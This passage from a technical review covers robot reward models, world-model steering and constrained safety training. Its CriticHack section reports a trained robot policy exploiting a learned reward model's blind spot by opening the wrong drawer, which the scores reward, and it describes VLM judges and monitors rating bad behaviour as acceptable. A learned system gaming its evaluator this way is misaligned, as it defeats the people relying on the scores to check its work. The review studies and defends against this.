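One could also leave the reward model as it is and estimate when its scores are unreliable. This requires some examples of failure, because successes alone can't be used to measure how often a model approves of failures. Many failure detectors set their alarm threshold using successful attempts, which limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee a limit on missed failures. Measuring an error rate takes much less failure data than training does. If a model approves 20 out of 100 representative failures, its true false-approval rate is probably between about 12% and 28%.

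The last alternative is to replace learned scores with rules that a computer can check. Tian and colleagues accept that rules are easier to debug and need less data, but think they have been hard to extend to the variety of the real world. They expect rules and learned scores to work together. Rules suit safety limits better than they suit judging how well a shirt is folded.

### Larger training sets with failures in them

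Two projects from 2026 trained reward models on much more bad behaviour. *RoboReward* describes models that score a completed attempt from 1 to 5. Most of the source videos were successful demonstrations, so the researchers turned them into failures by changing the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a partial success if the instruction is changed to putting the pepper on a shelf, and a complete failure if it is changed to cleaning the pot. The researchers also cut videos off before the task was finished. Together with the real failures in RoboArena, this gave about 45,000 scored training examples.

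The researchers then tested 22 VLMs on 2,831 examples with human-checked scores. The larger RoboReward model, with 8 billion parameters, was off by 0.67 points on average, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5 mini and 0.91 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for robotics. Most of the test examples came from the same relabelling and clipping process as the training data, which favours RoboReward. In FailBench, RoboReward had a balanced accuracy of only 0.62.

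In an ablation on the smaller model, removing the artificial failures raised its average error from 0.85 to 1.45 but barely changed its error on RoboArena's videos. RoboArena's failures are real, but they all come from one type of robot. Both the variety and the realism of failures therefore seem to matter for a general reward model.

For *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) collected over a million recordings of people and 21 kinds of robot, including many failures. Scoring progress at each moment of a failed attempt is hard, because progress may go up and down. Robometer therefore learns from comparisons as well as progress scores. Given two videos and an instruction, it predicts which video shows the instruction being carried out better. This lets it learn from a failed attempt without a progress score, by pairing it with a successful attempt that is labelled as better. The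 other pairs come from videos of different tasks and from rewound clips.

The table below shows the effect of each part, tested on 976 videos from scenes outside the training data. The first column measures how well final scores rank failed, partly successful and successful attempts, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The second measures how closely scores follow elapsed time in successful videos, a common test of reward models.

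| Training | Ranking of attempts | Correlation with time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Progress labels only | 0.31 | 0.93 |
| With comparisons | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.64 | 0.94 |

Comparisons and failures doubled the model's ability to tell good attempts from bad ones, and the common test hardly registered it.

Both projects also trained real robots, and counted successes in 20 trials per task:

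| Task | Before training | Rewards used in training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Put a toy monkey on a towel | 5% | RoboReward | 50% |
| | | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% |
| | | A person's success labels | 75% |
| Open a drawer | 10% | RoboReward | 80% |
| | | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 45% |
| | | A person's success labels | 90% |
| Single-stage task on another arm | 20% | Robometer | 85% |
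| | | RoboReward | 55% |

RoboReward's gains on the first two tasks and Robometer's on the third are much too large to be due to chance. Gemini's rewards led to only one extra success on the monkey task. The Robometer run took at most 45 minutes, and people only had to reset the scene. RoboReward did worse than Robometer on the third task because it often gave the maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object.

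These models learn how fully a robot has carried out an instruction, which is only part of what RLHF was meant to capture. Robometer's comparisons come from existing labels and edited videos, not from users choosing between two successful grasps. A demonstration in the training data that delivers a bag of crushed chips still counts as an expert demonstration.

### How false approvals accumulate

A reward model can look accurate and still approve many failed attempts, because a robot that is just starting to learn fails most of the time. Suppose 20 of the robot's first 100 attempts succeed, and the model approves 95% of successes and 20% of failures. It then approves 19 successes and 16 failures, so only 54% of the approved attempts are real successes. Yet the model has classified 83 of the 100 attempts correctly, and its balanced accuracy of 0.875 is higher than any model's in FailBench.

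If the model approved every success, the share of its approvals that are correct would rise only from 54% to 56%. If it approved 5% of failures instead of 20%, that share would rise to 83%. The share also rises as the robot improves. When the robot succeeds in 80 of 100 attempts, 95% of the original model's approvals are correct. The model's approvals are therefore least trustworthy at the start, when the robot most needs guidance.

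In imitation learning on approved attempts, 46% of the training data would show failures. In reinforcement learning, the effect depends on which failures the reward model approves. If its mistakes are random, every kind of failure earns approval 20% of the time and success earns it 95% of the time, so training still moves the robot towards success. But the 16 approved failures might all be the same behaviour, such as picking up the wrong bag. That behaviour then earns approval every time, slightly more often than success does, and a policy that maximises approval will always pick up the wrong bag.

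### How optimisation finds the errors

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, observed a milder version of this with Robometer and RoboReward. A simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The researchers trained the same starting policy with different rewards and used the simulator's own records to determine what it had done. They then ran some of the policies on a real arm, with 120 trials for each row of the table:

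| Reward used in training | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting policy) | 17% | 14% | 11% | 8% |
| True task completion | 31% | 16% | 20% | 10% |
| Robometer | 27% | 25% | 18% | 24% |
| RoboReward | 23% | 26% | not tested | not tested |

When language models are over-optimised, their true performance usually falls while the learned score keeps rising. Here true performance rose too, but the robot also opened the wrong drawer far more often. An engineer who tracked only the success rate would have missed this and concluded that Robometer was working.

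Testing the reward model beforehand would not have helped much either. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. For wrong-drawer failures alone, the rate was 54%, close to chance. But these made up only 17% of all failures, and the rate for the rest was 91%, so they had little effect on the overall rate ($0.17\times0.54+0.83\times0.91\approx0.85$).

The exact solution of the RLHF objective, with its weight of $e^{R/\beta}$ on each behaviour, explains why both outcomes grew. If $p_\beta(c)$ is the share of attempts that end in outcome $c$, then under light optimisation, where $\beta$ is large,

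$$\frac{\partial \log p_\beta(c)}{\partial(1/\beta)} = \mathbb{E}[R\mid c]-\mathbb{E}[R]$$

with both averages taken over the starting policy's attempts. An outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all attempts. It doesn't have to score higher than success. Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64, wrong drawers 0.61 and all attempts 0.32, which implies about 0.18 for the remaining failures, most of which had made little progress.

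If every attempt scored the average for its outcome, the formula with $\beta=0.5$ would raise successes from 17% to 30% of attempts and wrong drawers from 14% to 23%, and reduce the remaining failures from 69% to 47%. These figures are close to the measured results. Stronger optimisation, with $\beta=0.1$, gives 61% successes and 37% wrong drawers. A larger KL penalty would slow the growth in wrong drawers but not stop it, and would also slow the growth in successes.

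This suggests a test that engineers can run before training. They record a few hundred attempts by the starting policy, label each as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and compare the reward model's average scores for the three groups. If wrong-object failures score higher than the attempts they could replace, training should make them more common. On the drawer task, wrong-object failures could replace any other attempt. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube and leave a decoy alone. It chose cubes by position, so stacking the decoy mostly replaced stacking the red cube, and the relevant comparison was with successes.

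Luo and colleagues tried the test in nine studies, and its prediction was correct in all nine. They made seven of the predictions before any training. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in the one arrangement of cubes where the test predicted trouble, and fell to zero in the other two.

They also found a fix for training in simulation. After each attempt, the simulator returns every object the instruction doesn't mention to its starting position and renders the video again. Robometer scores the new version, so opening the upper drawer now earns no reward. Policies trained this way succeeded in 31% of simulated attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 16%, the same as with the true reward.

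The test covers only failures that someone has thought to label and that the starting policy already produces, but training can create new kinds. The repair only removes credit for moving the wrong object, so it would not help when a robot moves the right bag but crushes the chips.

### Which uses current models can support

Newer models still have these weaknesses. In November 2026, Liang, Lin and colleagues tested 27 reward models and VLMs, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on 1,117 videos of real robots running learned policies. Annotators had marked when each part of a task was completed and when it was undone, for example when a robot knocked over a shelf it had just filled with books.

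Final scores were fairly good at identifying the more successful attempts. When GPT-6.1 Sol scored several attempts at the same task, it gave the most complete one the highest score at least three quarters of the time, compared with less than half for a random choice. Complete successes were about twice as common among the tenth of attempts that Robometer or RoboReward scored highest as among attempts overall.

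Scores during an attempt were much worse, particularly at detecting setbacks:

| | Setbacks detected | Reported setbacks that were real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, given the whole video | 24% | 74% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, given two moments at a time | 36% | 33% |
| Robometer | 26% | 18% |
| RoboReward (smaller model) | 4% | 21% |

General VLMs recognised drops better than wrong placements. A falling object looks like a setback, but a cup put in the wrong place looks like a success unless the model checks the instruction. Hiding the decisive part of the scene lowered accuracy for nearly every model, and none had a way to report that the video didn't show enough. When VLMs compared two moments from a camera that showed nothing relevant, most still reported progress.

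The usual test misses all this. A "reward model" that ignores the video and reads a clock gets a perfect correlation with elapsed time.

How much these errors matter depends on how the scores are used. Filtering recordings or choosing the best of several attempts requires only a rough ranking, which the best models can provide. In reinforcement learning that rewards each step, the score must fall when the robot undoes its work, and training keeps producing new behaviour until the model overrates some of it. Liang, Lin and colleagues therefore recommend testing a reward model first on choosing between candidate actions and rejecting behaviour already known to be bad, then on small, controlled updates to the policy, and only then in full reinforcement learning.

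## Separating the prediction of consequences from their evaluation

A reward model that scores videos can't choose between proposed actions by itself, because the robot hasn't acted yet and there is no video. Scoring a proposed action requires predicting what will happen if the robot takes it and judging how good that outcome would be. The owner of a bag of chips can judge the outcome at a glance, but can't predict it from a list of motor commands.

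VLMs have the same weakness. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *From Foresight to Forethought*, trained an 11-billion-parameter VLM to take the robot's camera view and a planned series of movements, written as text, and describe what would happen. Its descriptions were right 37% of the time for grasping a cup and 36% for picking up a bag of chips. Their method, FOREWARN, leaves prediction to a world model, which learns from recordings what the robot will observe after given actions. The VLM only describes and judges the predicted outcomes. This is a form of policy steering, in which the system chooses among actions proposed by a fixed policy.

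### How FOREWARN chooses an action

Let $\mathbf{a}^1,\dots,\mathbf{a}^K$ be the proposed action plans, $o_t$ what the robot observes now, $\mathbf{o}$ what it would observe while carrying out a plan, and $\ell$ the user's instruction. The system looks for

$$\mathbf{a}^* = \arg\max_{\mathbf{a}\in\{\mathbf{a}^1,\dots,\mathbf{a}^K\}} \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{o}\sim P(\cdot\mid o_t,\mathbf{a})}\big[R(\mathbf{o};\ell)\big]$$

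Prediction is the job of $P$, and evaluation is the job of $R$. Nobody fits $R$ to comparisons. The VLM reads the instruction and picks a plan, which takes five steps:

1. A Diffusion Policy, trained on 100 demonstrations of the task, proposes 100 plans. A clustering algorithm reduces them to six distinct ones.
2. The world model compresses the current camera images into a short list of numbers and predicts how that list would change over the 64 steps of each plan.
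3. The VLM turns each prediction into a sentence, for example that the robot grasps the cup by its handle.
4. The same VLM reads the six sentences together with the instruction and picks the best plan.
5. The robot carries out that plan. In a task with two phases, such as moving a fork to a bowl, the system chooses again before the second phase.

For each task, the researchers recorded 250 attempts by the policy, including failures, and added the 100 demonstrations. They trained the world model on 300 of these 350 recordings. They then replaced the VLM's image encoder with the world model and fine-tuned the VLM on handwritten descriptions of what the robot had done. Fine-tuning made the descriptions much more accurate. FOREWARN described 87% of cup attempts and 75% of chip-bag attempts correctly from predictions alone. GPT-4o, which was not fine-tuned, described 61% and 43% correctly from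 images of the real attempts.

### Removing the world model or the descriptions

Wu and colleagues tested FOREWARN on a real robot arm with the cup, chip bag and fork tasks that Tian and colleagues had used for preference training. They first gave it the instructions it had trained on, such as picking up the bag without crushing the chips. Then they changed what the user wanted. The cup's handle was now covered in oil, the bag had to be held as securely as possible, and the fork needed a firm grip.

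| Success rate | Cup | Bag | Fork | Cup, new request | Bag, new request | Fork, new request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy alone | 30% | 20% | 10% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| FOREWARN | 80% | 70% | 70% | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| No world model | 40% | 20% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| No descriptions: the VLM picks from the raw predictions | 80% | 40% | 50% | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| No VLM: a classifier labels each prediction a success or failure | 80% | 70% | 70% | 0% | 10% | 20% |

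The paper gives 20 trials per rate, although its error margins fit 10. Either way, small differences in the table mean little.

Without a world model, steering hardly improved on the unsteered policy. When the request stayed the same, a simple classifier did as well as the VLM. When the request changed, the classifier did worse than the unsteered policy, because it had learned which grasps suited the old request. FOREWARN could follow the new request without new labels or training. But the new requests only reversed the ranking of grasps the policy could already perform, so the test doesn't show that FOREWARN could satisfy a request for something the policy couldn't already do.

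### When none of the proposals is good

FOREWARN always picks one of its six plans, even if all six would crush the chips. If a policy grasps the bag correctly in 20% of its samples, six random samples will include a correct grasp about 74% of the time ($1-0.8^6$). FOREWARN draws 100 samples first, which helps with rare grasps, but steering can't produce a grasp that the policy never samples.

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, give the VLM the extra option "none of the above". The VLM assigns a probability to every option, and the robot keeps those above a threshold. The researchers set the threshold using 80 labelled cases, so that the robot should keep all the right options at least 85% of the time. What happens next depends on what is left:

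- if one plan remains, the robot carries it out;
- if several options remain, it asks the user a question, such as which bin the cup should go in;
- if only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take control, and a small second network learns from the correction.

In 20 trials with deliberately vague instructions about where to put a cup, FOREWARN succeeded 50% of the time and carried out a wrong action 40% of the time. The new system succeeded in 65% of trials, carried out a wrong action in 10%, and correctly asked for help in the remaining 25%. After training on people's corrections, it succeeded in 80%.

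### Checking actions against a stated plan

Some VLAs write a short plan before they move, and then don't follow it. A robot that has to put soup and butter in a basket may write that it will pick up the soup, but then pick up the cream cheese instead. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a method that checks for this at run time. For each step of the plan, the VLA proposes ten action sequences. The system predicts where each would lead, and GPT-4o judges whether the final images match the written step. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

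All the experiments took place in simulation, and GPT-4o was the only judge. Copies of the simulator supplied the predictions, so prediction errors were rare. The results are therefore a best case for a real robot, which would need a learned world model or a detailed virtual copy of its surroundings.

| Success rate | No written plan | Plan, unchecked | Plan, checked by SEAL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
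| Familiar tasks | 85% | 89% | 97% |
| Reworded instructions | 73% | 86% | 95% |
| New background and camera angle | 28% | 25% | 45% |
| New combinations of familiar tasks | 16% | 38% | 53% |

The gain depends on having good candidate actions to choose from. When the VLA had learned from only ten tasks, checking did not help with new combinations (18% without it, 16% with it). Even the VLA with the most varied training put both the milk and the tomato sauce in the basket in only 2% of attempts, and SEAL raised this to 4%.

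SEAL also takes the plan as given. If the VLA writes that it will squeeze the middle of the bag, a perfect squeeze passes the check. Someone still has to make sure that the plan is what the user wants.

### People as judges of predicted behaviour

In both FOREWARN and SEAL, a VLM evaluates behaviour while the robot works. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) had real people judge behaviour generated by a world model. They used a simulated car-racing game, with no physical robot.

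The DROPJ method first trains a world model on 600 recorded drives. A person then drives inside the world model for about five minutes, sometimes going onto the grass on purpose, which does no harm there. The system cuts these drives into short clips and shows them in pairs to a labeller, who says whether each clip is safe and, if both are, which one is better.

A safe clip gets a label of 1 against an unsafe one, while the better of two safe clips gets only 0.75. With the Bradley–Terry loss, a label of 0.75 widens the gap in returns only up to $\log(0.75/0.25)\approx1.1$, but a label of 1 keeps widening it. The reward model therefore learns to prioritize staying off the grass over driving fast. During the game, the car samples many random action sequences, predicts the result of each with the world model, scores the predictions with the reward model, and carries out the start of the best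 sequence. It has no separately trained policy.

The main labeller answered 500 questions in about 66 minutes. In ten test drives, the car trained on these answers spent almost no time on the grass, significantly less than cars trained on plain preferences, though it covered less track than the best of them. The car trained on a second labeller's answers scored 2,086 on average and did not drive on the grass. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent with access to the true reward scored about 2,800, but spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass while learning. DROPJ's training involved no driving on the grass apart from the unsafe driving that the researchers had deliberately included in the recordings.

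Imaginary clips can be hard to judge. Of the 600 pairs that both labellers reviewed, both skipped the same 172, partly because the world model had generated scenes that made no sense. But the method worked surprisingly well even with a poor world model. The car drove somewhat worse with 25 recorded drives instead of 600, and became nearly useless only with 10.

Researchers also use generated videos to compare finished policies without running them on a robot. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to judge robot behaviour, describes systems in which people score the videos (VeoEval) or a model does (WorldEval and WorldGym). This works only if each video ends in the same success or failure as the real attempt would have, which Wan and colleagues call outcome preservation.

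This approach still requires physical trials, because the world model needs data to learn from. FOREWARN needed 250 robot attempts per task in addition to the demonstrations, which is not obviously less work than preference training. The approach saves work later because the same recordings can be reused for every new request about that task.

### When the prediction is wrong

When a system has separate parts, engineers can find out which one failed, which they couldn't do from the score that a single network outputs. Wu and colleagues did this for FOREWARN using 20 attempts per task. The world model was right for 80% of cup attempts and 75% of chip-bag attempts, the descriptions for 90% and 70%, and the final reasoning for 100% and 85%. They conclude that the world model is the main source of failure. For the bag, however, the descriptions were right slightly less often than the world model,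 so recording more attempts might not be enough.

A judge, human or not, can only evaluate what the world model depicts. FOREWARN's world model was trained on images of only 64 by 64 pixels, which lose fine detail. Cameras also don't record force. *Inference-time Policy Steering via Vision and Touch* (2026) describes a system whose world model predicts touch as well as images.

The predictions can also be false. Suppose whole chips are worth 10 to the user, crushed chips 3 and a dropped bag 0, and the evaluator knows these values exactly. The robot can grasp the bag by its edges, which sometimes drops it, or squeeze the middle, which usually crushes the chips. The world model has seen few crushed bags and predicts that a squeezed one will nearly always be fine:

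| | Edge grasp | Squeeze |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What really happens | 90% whole, 10% dropped | 20% whole, 80% crushed |
| True average value | 9.0 | 4.4 |
| What the world model predicts | 90% whole, 10% dropped | 95% whole, 5% crushed |
| Average value given to the evaluator | 9.0 | 9.65 |

The evaluator picks the squeeze and loses 4.6 points. It would pick the squeeze whenever the predicted chance of crushing, $c$, was below one in seven, since $10-7c>9$ exactly when $c<1/7$. Because the evaluator made no mistake, collecting more human preferences would not help.

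Proposing more plans can make matters worse. Suppose every plan would fail, and the world model wrongly predicts success for 5% of failing plans. If its errors are independent, at least one of six plans will look successful 26% of the time, and at least one of 100 will do so more than 99% of the time. The evaluator will then choose a plan that the world model got wrong.

FOREWARN also simplifies by passing on only the most likely outcome of each plan. A grasp that keeps the chips whole 60% of the time and drops the bag 40% of the time has an expected value of 6, but FOREWARN would evaluate it as if the chips always stayed whole. It would choose this grasp over one that reliably breaks a single chip, even if the user valued that result at 9.

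False predictions are hard to catch because they look convincing. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) explains that a world model works in stages, so an early error, such as misreading the first image, grows in later stages. Unfamiliar surroundings add to the risk. *GreenWAM* (2026) describes a robot whose predictions were accurate in familiar scenes. In one failed attempt, it correctly predicted that its actions would leave the blocks in the wrong order. In another, with unfamiliar clutter and lighting, the predicted scene diverged from the real one.

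One remedy is to make several predictions and distrust them when they disagree. Wan and colleagues' AHEAD system stops looking ahead when five sampled predictions differ too much. This check doesn't catch an error that all five share. The 85% target in the "none of the above" system doesn't cover such errors either, because Yuan and colleagues assume that the world model's predictions are always right.

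### The cost in time

FOREWARN takes 3.7 seconds to choose a plan: 0.1 seconds to run the world model, 1.3 to describe the six outcomes, and 2.3 to choose between them. SEAL averages 0.35 seconds per step with ten proposals and 0.15 with one. It keeps its steps this short by running GPT-4o in the background, where each query takes 7 to 10 seconds.

A 3.7-second delay for prediction matters little when a robot is picking up a bag of chips from a table, but a car at 50 km/h travels about 51 metres in that time. *Bind-WAM* (2026) reduces the delay by predicting the future only when the robot is unsure which object an instruction refers to. This saves time on easy steps, but a robot that is sure which bag to pick up may skip a prediction that could have shown it crushing the bag.

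## Treating safety as a constraint instead of a preference

A robot can predict the consequences of its actions correctly, score them as its engineers intended, and still put people at risk. Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut through a busy lobby. The shortcut saves time worth 10 points but carries a 1% risk of hitting someone, and the reward function deducts 500 points for hitting someone. The expected penalty is $0.01\times500=5$ points, so the shortcut has a net gain of 5 points and the robot takes it on every trip.

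A penalty above 1,000 points would stop the robot from taking this shortcut. But with a penalty of 1,001 points, it would still take a 5% risk of a collision to save time worth 100 points. With any finite penalty, a large enough time saving would outweigh hitting someone. Engineers could instead forbid any trip with a collision risk above 0.1%. The shortcut's risk is ten times that limit, so it would be forbidden however much time it saved.

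With a learned reward, nobody chooses the penalty for a collision. In 99 out of 100 videos of the shortcut, the parcel arrives early and nobody gets hurt, so people will tend to prefer those videos. If a video shows a collision, everyone rejects it, and the Bradley–Terry loss keeps widening the gap in returns for as long as training continues. The size of the penalty then depends largely on when the engineers stop training, rather than on how bad it is to hit someone.

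### How training enforces a limit

The standard way to write such a limit is a constrained Markov decision process. Engineers define one or more costs $c_i$ separately from the reward $r$, and set a limit $b_i$ on each. Training then looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_{i,t}\Big]\le b_i\ \text{ for every } i$$

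If the constraint limits the expected number of collisions to 0.001, it rules out always taking the shortcut, which would lead to an expected 0.01 collisions.

Reinforcement learning algorithms need a single quantity to maximise, so they turn the constraint into a penalty that adjusts itself. Write $J_r$ for the expected total reward and $J_c$ for the expected total cost. The policy maximises $J_r-\lambda J_c$, where the weight $\lambda$ is called a Lagrange multiplier. After each round of training, the algorithm updates it:

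$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda+\alpha\,(J_c-b)\big)$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ grows while the policy is over the risk limit and shrinks while it is under. Suppose $\lambda$ starts at 500 and the step size $\alpha$ is 10,000. While the robot takes the shortcut, its risk is 0.009 over the limit, so each update adds 90 to $\lambda$. After six updates, $\lambda$ is 1,040 and the penalty outweighs the benefit of the shortcut. The engineers only had to choose a limit on risk, because training adjusted the penalty automatically.

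However, a limit on average cost does not guarantee safety on every trip. Once the robot avoids the shortcut, its cost is zero and $\lambda$ falls by 10 per update until taking the shortcut again scores better than avoiding it. The robot then takes the shortcut, and $\lambda$ rises by 90. The robot therefore takes the shortcut in about one round out of ten. A policy that took it at random on one trip in ten would also meet the limit exactly, because its average risk is 0.1%, but the risk on each of those trips would still be 1%. Forbidding the shortcut requires a limit on the risk of each trip.

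An average can also hide rare disasters. A robot that commits 100 violations in 2% of its attempts and none in the rest averages 2 per attempt, the same as a robot that commits 2 every time. One remedy is to limit conditional value at risk, the average over the worst cases. Over the worst 5% of attempts, the first robot averages 40 violations and the second still averages 2.

### SafeVLA

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, applied constrained training to a robot in simulated homes. It had to find an object, pick one up, or do both in turn. The starting policy came from imitation learning. Each of these events cost 1:

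- the robot collides with something in a tight corner;
- it hits an object that it saw earlier but can no longer see;
- it disturbs fragile things near the object it is handling;
- it makes a precariously placed object fall, such as a knife on the edge of a table;
- it touches dangerous equipment, such as a lit stove.

Code in the simulator detects all five. For example, it finds the precarious objects by giving every object a tiny push and recording which ones move.

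The table shows the success rate and the average number of violations per attempt:

| | Find | Pick up | Find and pick up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation only | 43%, 13.5 | 86%, 10.3 | 14%, 14.0 |
| Reinforcement learning for the task only | 82%, 12.4 | 91%, 7.1 | 61%, 43.4 |
| The same, with a fixed safety penalty | 75%, 4.8 | 92%, 7.5 | 45%, 18.2 |
| SafeVLA | 87%, 1.9 | 93%, 0.4 | 64%, 8.1 |

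Compared with reinforcement learning for the task alone, SafeVLA reduced total violations by 84% and succeeded slightly more often. The researchers also tried a range of fixed penalties, but none that met the limit had as high a success rate as the self-adjusting penalty.

The robot had also learned some safe behavior that did not depend on succeeding at the task. On tasks it was almost certain to fail, it averaged 2.2 violations, compared with 71.7 for the robot trained only to complete tasks. It tended to explore cautiously for a while and then stop, whereas the other robot kept colliding with things.

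But the limit was generous. The researchers set it at 20% of the violations that the task-only robot settled at, which allows about 2.3 per attempt at finding an object. This avoids choosing an arbitrary number, but it makes the acceptable amount of harm depend on how many violations another robot committed. The limit also applied to the total over all five kinds of event, so a robot that scrapes fewer walls can knock down more knives and stay within it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that severity matters and depends on the setting, since broken glassware in a laboratory is worse than a dropped cup at home, but they leave severity weights to future work.

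The costs cover only hazards that someone has defined and that training includes. Training the robot in single rooms without the special hazards raised its violations on the finding task to 5.0 and lowered its success rate to 65%. The researchers also used GPT-4 to propose five new categories of unsafe behaviour, such as misusing appliances. SafeVLA averaged 0.5 violations of these, against 11.1 for the task-only robot. However, the original five definitions already caught at least 95% of the events in each new category, so the test provides little evidence about hazards outside those definitions. The researchers also ran a picking task on a physical robot, but published videos of it rather than success or violation rates.

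Two later projects change where the safety signal comes from. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a VLA under a constraint on costs predicted by a world model. This reduces the need for unsafe exploration, but the constraint is only as good as the predictions. *ShieldVLA* (2026) learns to estimate from camera images whether the robot can still avoid an unsafe state. Training focuses on the task while the robot can do so, and on recovery when it is close to the point where it no longer can. Across five benchmarks, this lowered violation costs by 57% compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 13 percentage points. A VLM scores safety during training, so nobody has to label costs by hand, but VLMs used as judges have often rated bad robot behaviour as acceptable.

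### SafeBranch

A simulator can count collisions at every step, but many household hazards depend on only one or two decisions. An agent that moves a peach from the fridge to a dirty plate should wipe the plate first and close the fridge afterwards, but it can complete the task without doing either.

In August 2026, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *SafeBranch*, described a way to train on those decisions. Their agent is a VLM that chooses steps such as "wipe plate" in a simulator. The training data comes from its own mistakes:

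1. The agent attempts a task. Logical conditions that come with the benchmark detect a violation, such as reaching for an electrical outlet with wet hands or leaving a sink running.
2. GPT-4o identifies the step responsible and writes a short hint.
3. The simulator returns to that step, and the agent uses the hint to choose a safe action.
4. A language model checks that the new action removes the hazard, keeps the task on course and makes sense without the hint. The system then deletes the hint.
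5. DPO trains the agent to favour the safe action over the original one in the same situation.

This is still preference training, and it puts no limit on harm. But both actions in a pair are supposed to lead to a completed task, so training on the pair does not teach the agent to accept a hazard in return for success.

The researchers trained on 475 pairs of safe and unsafe actions from 78 tasks and tested on 32 other tasks. The number of tasks completed safely rose from 1 to 9. Training only to imitate the safe actions resulted in 7 safe completions. DPO on whole trajectories resulted in none, probably because two whole attempts differ in many ways unrelated to safety. On 138 tasks with unfamiliar target objects, safe completion rose from 5% to 47%, compared with 43% for imitation. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from training on the safe actions, and contrasting them with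 unsafe ones adds a little more.

The agent also completed slightly fewer tasks, whether safely or not, finishing 19 of the 32 instead of 21. Ten of the 19 completions were unsafe, and nine of those ten left a hazard in place at the end. The researchers used the same 32 tasks to choose which version of the agent to report, so the results may be slightly inflated.

A physical robot can't go back to the moment before it touched the outlet. Lee and colleagues suggest that a person could block a dangerous action before the robot carries it out and supply a safe one. The two actions would then form a pair with the same starting point. They have not tried this on hardware.

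### Rules that apply while the robot runs

Training makes unsafe actions less likely, but nothing in SafeVLA or SafeBranch stops the finished policy from taking one. Other methods state a limit explicitly and apply it during the task. They differ in who decides what counts as harm and in how the robot recognises it:

| | Who defines harm | How the robot recognises it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constrained training | Engineers who write the cost functions | The simulator reports it in training; afterwards the policy relies on what it learned |
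| Written rules | Developers, using generated rules and people's safety judgements | A language model or VLM applies the rules to the scene |
| Temporal logic | An expert who writes each rule as a formula | Perception software reports facts, and a monitor checks the formula |
| Action filter | An engineer who sets distances, speeds or forces | Sensors measure the robot's surroundings, and a calculation checks each action |

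Written rules for a robot are often called a constitution. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Google DeepMind generated such rules automatically, tailored them to particular environments and amended them to agree better with a benchmark called ASIMOV. The first version of ASIMOV scored models on how well their judgments of safe or unsafe matched people's, according to *Gemini Robotics* (2025).

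*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced the second version, which draws on injury reports from about 100 American hospitals and on safety standards for industrial robots. In one case, a three-year-old has a pill from their grandmother's pill case in their mouth. A model has to identify the likely injury, rate its severity and predict whether a proposed action would help. Five people answered the same questions, and the researchers dropped cases on which the five disagreed too much. This makes the answers more reliable, but it also removes the cases in which people have different ideas of harm.

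The best models of September 2025 identified the type of injury from text about 92% of the time. They were worse at predicting how an action would affect the risk, with a top score of 74%. GPT-5's accuracy at recognising risks was 40% lower on videos than on text. In another test, models received a rule about the robot's body, such as a ban on lifting anything over 20 kg, and had to point to the objects in a picture that the robot could handle. Every model broke the rule in more than a third of cases. Training a Gemini robotics model on 200 examples, with a penalty for pointing at forbidden objects, brought its violation rate below every other model's.

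The latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests a model that directs a robot through a VLA. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) says it measures whether the model refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when unsure. Google released ASIMOV-Agentic in July 2026 with a new model, Gemini Robotics ER 2. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) says the model stops a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear. But Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that stopping for people is not a guaranteed, safety-rated feature. The model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), also tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work.

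Temporal logic removes the ambiguity of ordinary language. It adds operators such as "always" ($\mathbf{G}$) and "until" ($\mathbf{U}$) to statements that are true or false at each moment. A rule that the robot must stay in the kitchen until it has turned off the burner becomes

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{burner on}\rightarrow(\text{in kitchen}\ \mathbf{U}\ \text{burner off})\big)$$

A monitor can check every plan against this formula and block those that break it. But the formula doesn't cover gas leaks, and the monitor can't catch a violation if the camera system fails to detect that the burner is on. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) adds that monitors of this kind stop the task when they find a problem and struggle with hazards that arise along the way. Stopping isn't enough when a burner is lit, because the robot still has to turn it off.

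An action filter leaves the policy in charge but changes any action that would cross a boundary. One common design uses a control barrier function, a quantity $h$ that is positive in safe situations and zero at the boundary. The filter finds the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies

$$\dot h \ge -\gamma h$$

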